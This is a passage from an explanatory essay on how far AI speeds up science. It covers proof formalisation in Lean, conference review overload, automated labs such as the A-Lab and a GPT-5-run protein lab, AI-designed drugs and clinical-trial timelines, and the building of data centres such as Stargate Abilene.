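Some proofs are far longer than Wiles's. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries, takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors, according to Scientific American. A contributor to Lean Zulip (2024), a forum for Lean's users, thought it hopeless to ask people to formalise such a long proof and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI.

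Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom Math has since used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The staff set a loose structure, and the agents worked in parallel and found tasks for themselves. Later checks now take less work, because a new proof in the field can refer to theorems already in Lean.

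Mathematics is the best example so far for the view that AI will remove the limits on its own effects. Verification was a binding limit, and AI eased it within about a year by making proofs much easier to formalise. The main assumption of the cost-of-verification model fails in mathematics.

### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean establishes that a statement follows from the axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. If someone wrote down Fermat's Last Theorem and forgot to exclude zero, the statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. If someone accidentally required the exponent to be both above 2 and below 2, the statement would be trivially true, because no such number exists. Lean would accept the proof, but it wouldn't be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

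For Fermat's Last Theorem, this risk is small. The statement fits on one line, uses only whole numbers and powers, and matches the one Mathlib already contained. Nobody needs to read the 29,500 intermediate theorems to be sure of the last one. The statements of more specialised results are harder to read. In November 2026, Axiom extended Alpöge's result to two large classes of number systems. According to Inc. Russia, the 1.33 million lines of code take three published theorems as extra axioms, so specialists must compare the formal versions of these with the original papers. That is far less work than reading the whole proof, but only a few people can do it.

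The checker also doesn't help anyone understand a proof. Buzzard called the Fermat formalisation extraordinary, but said it reveals nothing new about mathematics, only about what formalisation can now do. Anthropic doesn't think a formal proof should replace one that people can follow.

### More papers than anyone can read

Human attention has become the scarce resource. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that AI tools increasingly produce work as good as a major conference paper almost entirely by themselves. For 2027, one such conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or more without new rules, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. It adopted new rules, but the public list of STOC submissions still contains 1,665 papers.

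The programme committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, every member would have to read about 50, compared with 24 when there were 800 submissions. Outside reviewers take on some of this reading, but they are busy with other conferences that are growing too. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

The committee's main worry is that people can now solve an important open problem without understanding it or knowing why anyone cares about it, so few of the new rules concern whether a paper is correct. STOC limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions under their authors' names and holds human authors responsible for them. Authors must also explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects them to judge the work themselves. The videos show whether authors understand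 their papers, but only if someone watches them, which would take almost 700 hours at 25 minutes each. The committee calls the rules experiments, and the first results will come with its decisions in February 2027.

How much this shortage slows mathematics depends on who uses the results. An AI agent can build on a Lean theorem that no human has read, and Buzzard considers the AI-written proofs robust enough for that. Engineers who need a correct algorithm may not care why it works. But a mathematician who wants to learn from a proof, or a committee deciding whom to hire, needs somebody to read it. So the shortage mostly shifts progress towards results that machines can use before people understand them.

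### The A-Lab's new materials

Computers can predict new materials much faster than chemists can make them. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was an attempt to close that gap. According to Berkeley Lab (2023), the A-Lab had three robotic arms, eight furnaces and about 200 starting powders, and could process 100 to 200 samples a day. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published the results of a 17-day run in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World, the A-Lab performed 21 experiments a day and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted.

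The robots mixed and heated the powders, but a grey powder from a furnace could be almost anything. The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal reflects X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ for which

λ = 2d sin θ

where d is the distance between neighbouring layers of atoms. Every crystal has several such distances, so its reflections form a pattern of peaks that works like a fingerprint. To identify a powder, one calculates the pattern for each compound it might contain and adjusts the mixture until the calculated peaks match the measured ones. In the A-Lab, machine-learning software interpreted the results.

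Two different crystals can have almost the same fingerprint. If a compound contains two metals, for example, they can alternate in a regular order or be scattered at random over the same positions. The distances between layers are nearly the same in both cases. Regular order adds a few extra peaks, but these can be too faint to notice. Critics, among them the chemist Robert Palgrave, argued that many of the A-Lab's supposedly new, ordered compounds were probably disordered ones that chemists already knew. They concluded in a published critique that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

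Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, conceded in a reply covered by VentureBeat that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, and added that the aim had been to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do. More than a year after the original paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that they had rechecked the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of 40 identifications and found the other four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. With that compound also removed from the attempts, the success rate falls from 71 to 63 per cent. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

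The robots did make most of what the software reported, which was an achievement in 2023. The mistake was in claiming that the materials were new, the claim that mattered most to other chemists. To know that a material is new, one must identify it precisely and compare it with everything chemists have made before, and the A-Lab's software was not good enough at this. It took more than a year to settle what the compounds were, compared with 17 days to make them.

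### GPT-5 in charge of a laboratory

In a later experiment, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories, chose a goal that is much easier to check. They wanted to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with salts, sugars, DNA for the desired protein and other ingredients. Dozens of ingredients interact, so good recipes are hard to guess. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the amount by its brightness.

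In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 model design plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus known amounts of the protein for comparison. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, kept them warm for about 20 hours, measured the glow and sent the results back to GPT-5, which wrote up its conclusions and designed the next round.

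| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 started without any experimental data |
| 1 | 32 | GPT-5 received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Staff added ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | GPT-5 got web access, analysis tools, more data and a paper with the best earlier recipe; staff improved the DNA and the cell extract |
| 4 | 62 | Little |
| 5 | 128 | Staff selected designs by a new scoring method |

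The six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 recipes. With all other runs included, the laboratory tested about 36,000. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the $698 that Olsen and colleagues had achieved in 2025. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors.

GPT-5's contribution is hard to isolate. The big improvement came in round 3, when the staff changed the DNA and the cell extract at the same time as GPT-5 received the competitors' recipe. No human team worked on the same problem with the same robots for comparison. The $698 figure comes from the earlier publication, not from a new measurement in Ginkgo's laboratory. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, also warns against giving AI all the credit.

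Ginkgo's staff did much of the work. They wrote all the instructions for the robots, prepared the ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When copies of the same recipe gave very different results in the first round, the staff changed the stock solutions until the typical variation on a plate fell to 17 per cent. They bought the ingredients GPT-5 suggested, except for most of the enzymes, which no supplier sold. They also tested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes, and the record price comes from those tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the experiment needed human oversight and covered a single protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard test detected six and a more sensitive one detected nine.

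Even so, other laboratories can readily check this experiment's result, because a brightness reading with known standards on the same plate leaves little room for interpretation. Throughput limited the work more than checking did. Each reaction took 20 hours, or up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, regardless of the model's speed. But six reactions of 20 hours add up to only five days, so most of the six months went into other work, such as preparing materials, running many plates and improving the process. Better automation could shorten much of that work.

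### An enzyme system with no known function

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The search started from reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that more than 200,000 of them were searched. About 950 agents worked on the search for 21 hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents picked out 3,500 of the enzymes, then narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of them. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's best-known gene-editing tools.

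Researchers already knew about the enzyme. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, the new part was the system around it, which includes the repeats and a second protein whose function is also unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research, which he had shared with Claude, described the same system. But he did not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately.

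Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for such a search. But the search could only show that the pattern exists. To learn what the system does, biologists have to experiment, for example by removing the gene and seeing what happens to the virus, or by purifying the proteins and testing whether they alter DNA. Anthropic's scientists have begun laboratory work, but by 9 October nobody had established the system's function or shown that it can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. The 21 hours are therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI can deliver a new gene-editing tool, and this system may turn out to have no use.

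### Can simulation replace measurement?

In some areas, computers can now predict the result of an experiment reliably enough that researchers don't have to wait for the laboratory. Working out the three-dimensional structure of a protein used to take a whole PhD, but AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts one in seconds. AI models have also become very good at short-term weather forecasts.

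Both successes relied on a huge stock of earlier measurements. Duraisamy guesses that the data behind AlphaFold took 100,000 PhD-years to collect, and points out that the weather models built on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on combining them with sensor data. AlphaFold also solved one particular problem, predicting a protein's static structure from its sequence. Where no such archive exists, somebody has to take the measurements first. But automated laboratories could build new archives much faster than PhD students did. The Ginkgo experiment alone produced almost 150,000 data points in six months.

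The same experiment shows that a prediction can miss something important. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 grams in the wells of the plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid there. A simulation of the chemistry that ignored the shape of the container would have been wrong by a factor of about ten. GPT-5 had been trained on a great deal of biology before round 0, but its recipes kept getting cheaper as it received data, so its prior knowledge could not replace the tests. If the A-Lab's critics are right, its predictions had a similar weakness, because the calculations described ordered crystals and the furnaces produced disordered ones.

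Simulation is more useful for choosing what to measure. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 candidate molecules work and a laboratory can test 100 of them. Testing at random finds one that works. If a simulation ranks the candidates so well that half of the top 100 work, the same laboratory finds 50. But as long as people must test every candidate before accepting it, the gain cannot exceed one divided by the original success rate, which is a hundredfold in this example. For the A-Lab, where 36 of 57 attempts succeeded, even perfect predictions would have multiplied successes per attempt by only about 1.6.

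Protein design has gained a lot because its success rate used to be low. Binders are small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and engineers used to spend months on each target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts* describes how Claude chose where on each target to attach, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates by computer. In one mode it had up to 12,500 hours of processor time within 48 hours, equivalent to about 260 processors running continuously. Laboratory tests then showed that some of the designs worked, meaning only that they attached to their targets. The computer work replaced most of the failed experiments, but laboratory tests were still needed to confirm the designs, and human trials would be needed to show whether a protein helps patients.

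## Testing new medicines in people

Before doctors can prescribe a new medicine, its developer has to show in trials that it is safe and helps patients. A trial is a form of verification, but its speed depends largely on throughput, because doctors have to find patients, treat them and wait for the outcome.

### From target to approval

Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein involved in the disease. Researchers choose a target, look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule and test it in animals. In phase 1, a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, takes the drug so that doctors can check its safety and find a suitable dose. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. The developer then applies for approval, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug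 Administration (FDA).

The lengths and patient numbers in the table come from Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a study for the US health department. The success rates are for 2014 to 2023 and come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*

| Stage | Average length (months) | People per trial | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 31.2 | – | – |
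| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 28% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 55% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | – | 92% |

Multiplying the success rates shows that only 6.7 per cent of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. Companies drop some of the others because they seem unlikely to sell, not because they are useless or dangerous.

The stages overlap. A company starts phase 2 an average of 16.6 months after starting phase 1, before all the phase 1 trials have finished. With similar overlaps in the later phases, the whole path takes 9.8 years. More recently, Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) put clinical development alone at 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 4,364 industry trials that finished or reached their main goal in 2025, 11 per cent fewer than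 the year before.

### Where the time goes

Some of the delay is biological, and faster computers cannot shorten it. A psoriasis trial can measure whether skin has cleared after 16 weeks, but a trial of an osteoporosis drug has to run for three to five years before enough participants have broken a bone.

Much of the rest is logistical. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Companies also lose time between trials deciding whether to continue, finding staff and preparing the next study. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. Somebody also has to make the drug and ship it, sometimes refrigerated, to dozens of hospitals.

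Regulators add time before and after testing in people. In the United States, a company needs permission from the FDA and an ethics board before it first gives a drug to people. The final review takes 16.2 months on average, including the time the company spends answering questions.

Better organisation can save a lot of the logistical time. In an adaptive platform trial, several drugs share the same hospitals and infrastructure. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* uses data from such a trial in ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and assumes that phases 2 and 3 together take 37 months. Running the two phases one after the other typically takes 6.7 years, about three and a half years more. That difference is longer than the whole first stage in the table. According to the paper, any trial that combines the two phases can save this time, with or without a shared platform.

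### If discovery took no time

If AI found a perfect candidate instantly and nobody needed animal tests, development would shorten by 31.2 months, from 9.8 years to 7.2, making it 1.36 times as fast.

The speed-up depends on how long discovery takes now. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* gives an average of six years, which would raise the speed-up to 1.84. If clinical development takes ten years, as it did in 2025, and discovery takes 31.2 months, the speed-up is only 1.26. Under all these estimates, a drug that AI designed today would reach patients in seven to ten years.

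### If twice as many drugs passed phase 2

AI could help more by choosing drugs that work. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate of the three phases, so suppose AI doubled that rate from 28 to 56 per cent and changed nothing else. The next table follows 1,000 drugs from the start of phase 1. Its estimates of how many people take part are based on Sertkaya and Berger's averages of 1.71 trials per drug in phase 1, 1.52 in phase 2 and 2.66 in phase 3.

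| | Today | Phase 2 success doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering phase 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drugs entering phase 2 | 470 | 470 |
| Drugs entering phase 3 | 132 | 263 |
| Drugs approved | 67 | 133 |
| People in all trials | 476,000 | 696,000 |
| People per approved drug | 7,100 | 5,200 |

Better prediction eases a throughput limit by helping companies waste fewer phase 1 and phase 2 trials on drugs that fail. The same number of these trials now yields twice as many useful drugs, so approvals double even though no trial runs any faster.

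But the extra drugs all need phase 3 trials, which are the largest. If companies could not recruit more people than they do today, they would have to start with fewer drugs, and approvals would rise by 37 per cent instead of 100. The real gain is probably between the two, since a company with a promising drug can usually pay for more hospitals to join its trial, but hospitals and patients are already hard to find.

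### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine says its pill rentosertib is the first drug to reach phase 3 trials that was discovered and designed with generative AI. The pill is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. One of Insilico's AI systems proposed a protein called TNIK as the target, and another generated molecules to block it. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trials, says that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

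*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the drug's developer went from target to a candidate ready for formal preclinical work in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives the usual time as three to five years. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

In the phase 2a trial, doctors at 21 sites in China treated 71 adults for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four roughly equal groups: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, and placebo. Patients kept taking their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but the doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on 60 mg once a day and fell by an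 average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo. A gain of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to patients. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of side effects in all groups, including placebo. A few patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium.

This is a promising result from a very small trial. Each group had about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have shifted its average considerably. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years, and all the patients were in China. Drugs for lung diseases have a poor record. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts their chance of approval from phase 1 at 4.5 per cent, the lowest of any field.

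Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports a target of 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals. The patients will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and doctors will compare how much lung capacity each group loses.

The trial's registry entry gives October 2029 as the estimated date of the main results, 37 months after the first dose. Treating the last patient to join takes 12 of those months, which leaves about two years for recruitment and analysis, even though each hospital has to find only seven patients on average. Phase 3 alone will take twice as long as the discovery work that AI sped up. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, but the registry's date already rules out three years.

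It could have taken even longer. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped phase 2b in China, the phase that would normally have helped it choose the dose and confirm the effect in a larger group of patients. The phase 3 trial will still measure whether the drug works, but if the dose is wrong, Insilico may not find out until 2029, after 320 people have taken part.

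### The record of AI-designed drugs

As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the biotech company Nimbus discovered and Takeda is developing. In two phase 3 trials, about 70 per cent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* that it also beat Sotyktu, an approved rival, in a direct comparison. The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

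Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but the target was already well known. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said he would not call it the first approved AI drug. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so approval next March would come about seven years later. That is roughly the time the first calculation gives for a drug whose discovery took no time.

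Another drug in phase 3 is GB-0895, an antibody against severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it optimised with AI. Its two trials need 786 people each. The first patient received the drug in January 2026, and the company does not expect to finish recruiting until the first half of 2028.

These late-stage drugs are too few to give a meaningful success rate, but more have completed the earlier phases. *Redefining drug discovery* describes an analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (88 per cent) had succeeded in phase 1 by the end of 2023. In phase 2, about 40 per cent succeeded. ProMarket, citing the same analysis by Boston Consulting Group, treats 40 per cent as normal for the industry. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a data company, sees the same figure as an improvement on an industry average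 of 29 per cent. The analysis covers so few molecules that two or three more successes or failures would noticeably change these rates.

A newer comparison supports the less optimistic reading. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies that verifiably used AI with similar companies that did not. The AI group had a phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent, well above that of the other group, but did no better in phase 2. The AI group is also small, but comparing it with similar companies makes the result more credible than a comparison with a historical average.

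*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and whether it reaches the blood and stays there long enough. AI has become good at designing molecules that meet these requirements. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so a well-designed molecule still fails if its target is wrong. Most AI projects also choose known targets, which have fewer safety surprises, so part of the phase 1 advantage may come from that choice. Rentosertib is more interesting than most because AI chose its target as well.

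Even the phase 1 result is less remarkable than it looks. Norstella reports that more than 75 per cent of all drugs passed phase 1 in 2006–08, so the AI group has only matched a level the whole industry once reached. The industry's rate later fell partly because companies learned to spot weak drugs sooner and stop developing them.

Raising the phase 1 success rate also saves little testing. If it rose from 47 to 75 per cent and the later rates stayed the same, 1,000 drugs would yield 106 approvals instead of 67. But the additional drugs would take up places in the larger trials that follow, and most would fail there. With a fixed number of trial participants, approvals would rise by only about 7 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the phase 2 success rate doubled.

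Some AI-designed drugs have failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists REC-994, from Recursion, which showed limited benefit, and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped after seeing a competitor's data. IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger halted another drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths. Drugs designed without AI fail in the same ways, so these cases are weak evidence about AI in particular, but they show that AI-designed drugs still need thorough testing in people.

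### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's 2024 essay contains the best-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine. He expects 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the five to ten years after there is an AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That progress would include eliminating most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. He imagines millions of virtual biologists that not only analyse data but also plan experiments, direct robots or people to carry them out and invent new methods.

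Amodei argues that a few broad discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a lack of cleverness delayed such discoveries, more cleverness could bring them ten times as fast, especially since many do not depend on one another. But Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into a year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

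As for trials, he thinks they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The statistics support him on this point. To detect a difference d between the average results of two groups, when individual results vary with a standard deviation s, a trial needs roughly

16 × (s/d)²

patients in each group. A drug with twice the effect therefore needs only a quarter of the patients. Amodei also points to the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months, and argues that even this was too slow. With very effective drugs and better laboratory models, he expects about a year from start to finish for each drug, with many drugs in trials at once.

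Even a drug that works very well has to be tested in many people, because rare harms are hard to find in a small trial. Zasocitinib works so well that about a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to show that it beats a placebo, but Takeda based its application on results from nearly 3,000 patients. If a side effect occurs in one person in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A better-designed molecule might have fewer side effects, but researchers would still have to check for them.

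Based on the same averages as before, each approval would still need about 2,100 trial participants even if every drug succeeded in every phase. The number of people who take part in trials today would then be enough for 3.4 times as many approvals. A tenfold increase would also require smaller trials or more participants. Approvals are a crude measure of progress, because one cure for a common cancer would be worth more than dozens of slightly better pills.

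In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo, the co-founder of a project to reform trials, responds to a later interview in which Amodei repeated the one-year estimate. She mainly objects that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten hospitals takes the same time whether the drug is good or bad.

Osteoporosis, the disease that makes bones brittle, is an example of how good prediction isn't enough to get many drugs into late-stage trials. Researchers can test drugs for it unusually reliably in rats, and 83.7 per cent of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two candidates are in late-stage trials. Fractures are rare even among people at high risk, so a phase 3 trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

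Slow trials also shift research towards diseases for which trials give quick results. In blood cancers, the FDA bases 92 per cent of approvals on early signs of benefit rather than survival, compared with about half in solid tumours. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found 112 per cent more private research investment in blood cancers and attributed the gap to shorter trials. By the same logic, companies would use AI to develop many drugs for fast-moving diseases and few against ageing, because a trial measuring lifespan could take decades.

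She also points out that AI needs data from people to predict what happens in people. Most systems learn from cell and animal data, and animal results often do not carry over to people. If only trials can provide the missing data, AI cannot make trials unnecessary until researchers have run many more of them. Small early trials are the most useful because researchers can run them quickly and learn from each one.

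A reader at Asimov Press replied that the limits of current technology are not very relevant to a scenario in which AI produces a century of progress. This is partly right, because an AI that found a reliable blood test for ageing could replace decades of waiting with months, and Amodei mentions such a test as perhaps the most important thing needed. But researchers would first have to follow people long enough to know that the test predicts how long they live. The evidence so far favours Teslo's view of the next ten years of trials, though Amodei may well be right about the speed of discovery before trials begin.

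### Faster rules and what they give up

Regulators are also adopting AI. Roland reports that the FDA has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and that Japan's regulator has created the post of chief AI technology officer. Companies already use AI to draft documents, choose hospitals and match patients to trials. In his Applied Clinical Trials article, IQVIA executive Brian O'Dwyer hopes AI will also shorten the gaps between trials. IQVIA would be well placed to sell that service. Teslo expects only small gains from such tools unless the rules also change.

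A faster final review gives up the least, because the FDA still examines the same kind of evidence. In September 2026, Takeda announced that the FDA had accepted its application for zasocitinib under priority review, with a decision expected about six months later. But even an instant review would save only the 16.2 months that the average drug spends at this stage.

Countries can also let trials start sooner. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and the company then notifies the regulator. People in the industry told Teslo that patients there receive their first dose about twice as fast as in the United States. The regulator can still inspect or stop a trial, but it doesn't check the plan beforehand. Teslo calls this second check redundant, but she would give American ethics boards more expertise before they took over the FDA's part, which suggests that the FDA's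 check currently does some good. Faster starts would help most with the small trials that AI could learn from.

Larger savings come from accepting an early sign of benefit, called a surrogate endpoint, in place of the outcome that patients care about. In osteoporosis, a trial could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. A drug might improve the measurement without helping anyone, so regulators want proof that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The effort to prove this for bone density took 12 years. Teslo attributes the difficulty mainly to data scattered among companies, little incentive to pay for the work, and a long, opaque approval process, rather than to the science. AI could help find new surrogates, but it cannot make rival companies share their data.

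Regulators could also ask for fewer trials. Sertkaya and Berger write that FDA approval requires two phase 3 trials. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking better than a placebo in one trial, but only a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. Dropping the second trial would free hundreds of patients for other drugs. It would save less time, because companies often run the two side by side, as Generate is doing with its asthma drug.

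## Building data centres when money is plentiful

A data centre is a building full of chips that train and run AI models. Most of what its builders have to wait for can be bought, whereas a drug company cannot pay to shorten a 52-week trial. Zhou, in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages, half planned data centers delayed*, puts 2026 spending on AI capacity by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at more than $650 billion. This spending is a good test of how fast physical supply can grow when buyers will pay almost anything for speed.

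### One site from land to operation

One of the world's largest data centres is in Abilene, Texas. The developer Crusoe is building it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Its eight buildings can draw about 1.2 gigawatts (GW), slightly more than a large nuclear power plant produces.

Work on the site began before ChatGPT existed. In December 2021, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2021) announced that the city and county had approved a campus of 200 megawatts (MW), with room to grow beyond a gigawatt (1,000 MW). The original plan was to mine cryptocurrency there, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The campus needed a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from long-distance lines. Work on the first substation began in May 2022, according to *Abilene Data Center Development*, an account by the contractor,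 Mortenson.

The research institute Epoch AI compiles *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a log of the data centre's buildings, from satellite images, filings and company statements. Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings at the end of May 2024. The first chips arrived in June 2025, and the first building was fully running by late September, 16 months after work began. Oracle had handed over six buildings by September 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November.

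Local permits were not a major obstacle. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) announced approval for up to eight buildings in March 2025, and Associated Construction Publications describes the city's permitting process as very short. Finding skilled workers took more effort. Rosendin, the electrical contractor, had about 1,800 of them in Abilene at the peak and brought people from 37 states to its sites in West Texas. It also made 60 per cent of the electrical infrastructure in a factory, which saved a lot of labour on site.

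Sixteen months is very fast, but a new site would need longer, because Abilene had land, approval and a substation before anyone planned an AI data centre there. The campus took nearly five years from the first approval. According to Data Center Dynamics, the original schedule was to supply power to the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and to the other six in mid-2026. The first two started three and six months late, and the last two started about four months late.

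### The slowest steps

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that getting from buying land to a finished data centre can take more than four years. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the industry. The table's waits for grid connections, turbines and other electrical equipment also come from them, and the transformer figures come from Zhou. The building time comes from Sightline Climate (2026), another data company, and the turbine dates for Abilene come from Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*.

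| Step | Wait in 2026 | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 7–10 years in several metropolitan areas | Substation work began in 2022 |
| Large transformers | Up to 5 years (2–2.5 years before 2020) | Three temporary units filled the gap |
| Gas turbines | Several years | 13 months for the first 360 MW |
| Most other critical electrical equipment | More than a year | Arrived before the electricians needed it |
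| Construction | 12–18 months | 16 months for the first building |
| Filling a building with chips | – | About three months |

Connecting to the grid is the slowest step wherever the local grid is full. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) explains why. Before a grid operator connects a new project, it simulates the grid at peak demand and works out which lines and substations would overload. Somebody then has to upgrade them. Joining the queue costs little, so developers ask for connections in several places, or before they have a customer. When one withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the studies for projects further back. The typical American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a separate queue with similar problems.

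In Texas, that queue had grown to 474 GW by August 2026, about five times the state grid's record demand. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT, the grid operator, sorted the requests in September, it conditionally put 66 GW in its top tier and excluded 302 GW from its first group study.

Electrical transformers cost little compared with the chips, but a data centre can't run without them, so a shortage can delay the whole project. One insulating part inside the largest transformers now takes three to five years to arrive. Manufacturers are expanding, but a new factory takes two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced one in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect to open it until 2028.

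The shortage of memory chips has raised their price. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who estimated that memory costs had risen roughly fivefold since early 2025. AI companies have been able to pay the higher price, so it is makers of consumer products who have been left without enough chips.

### Built, delayed and cancelled

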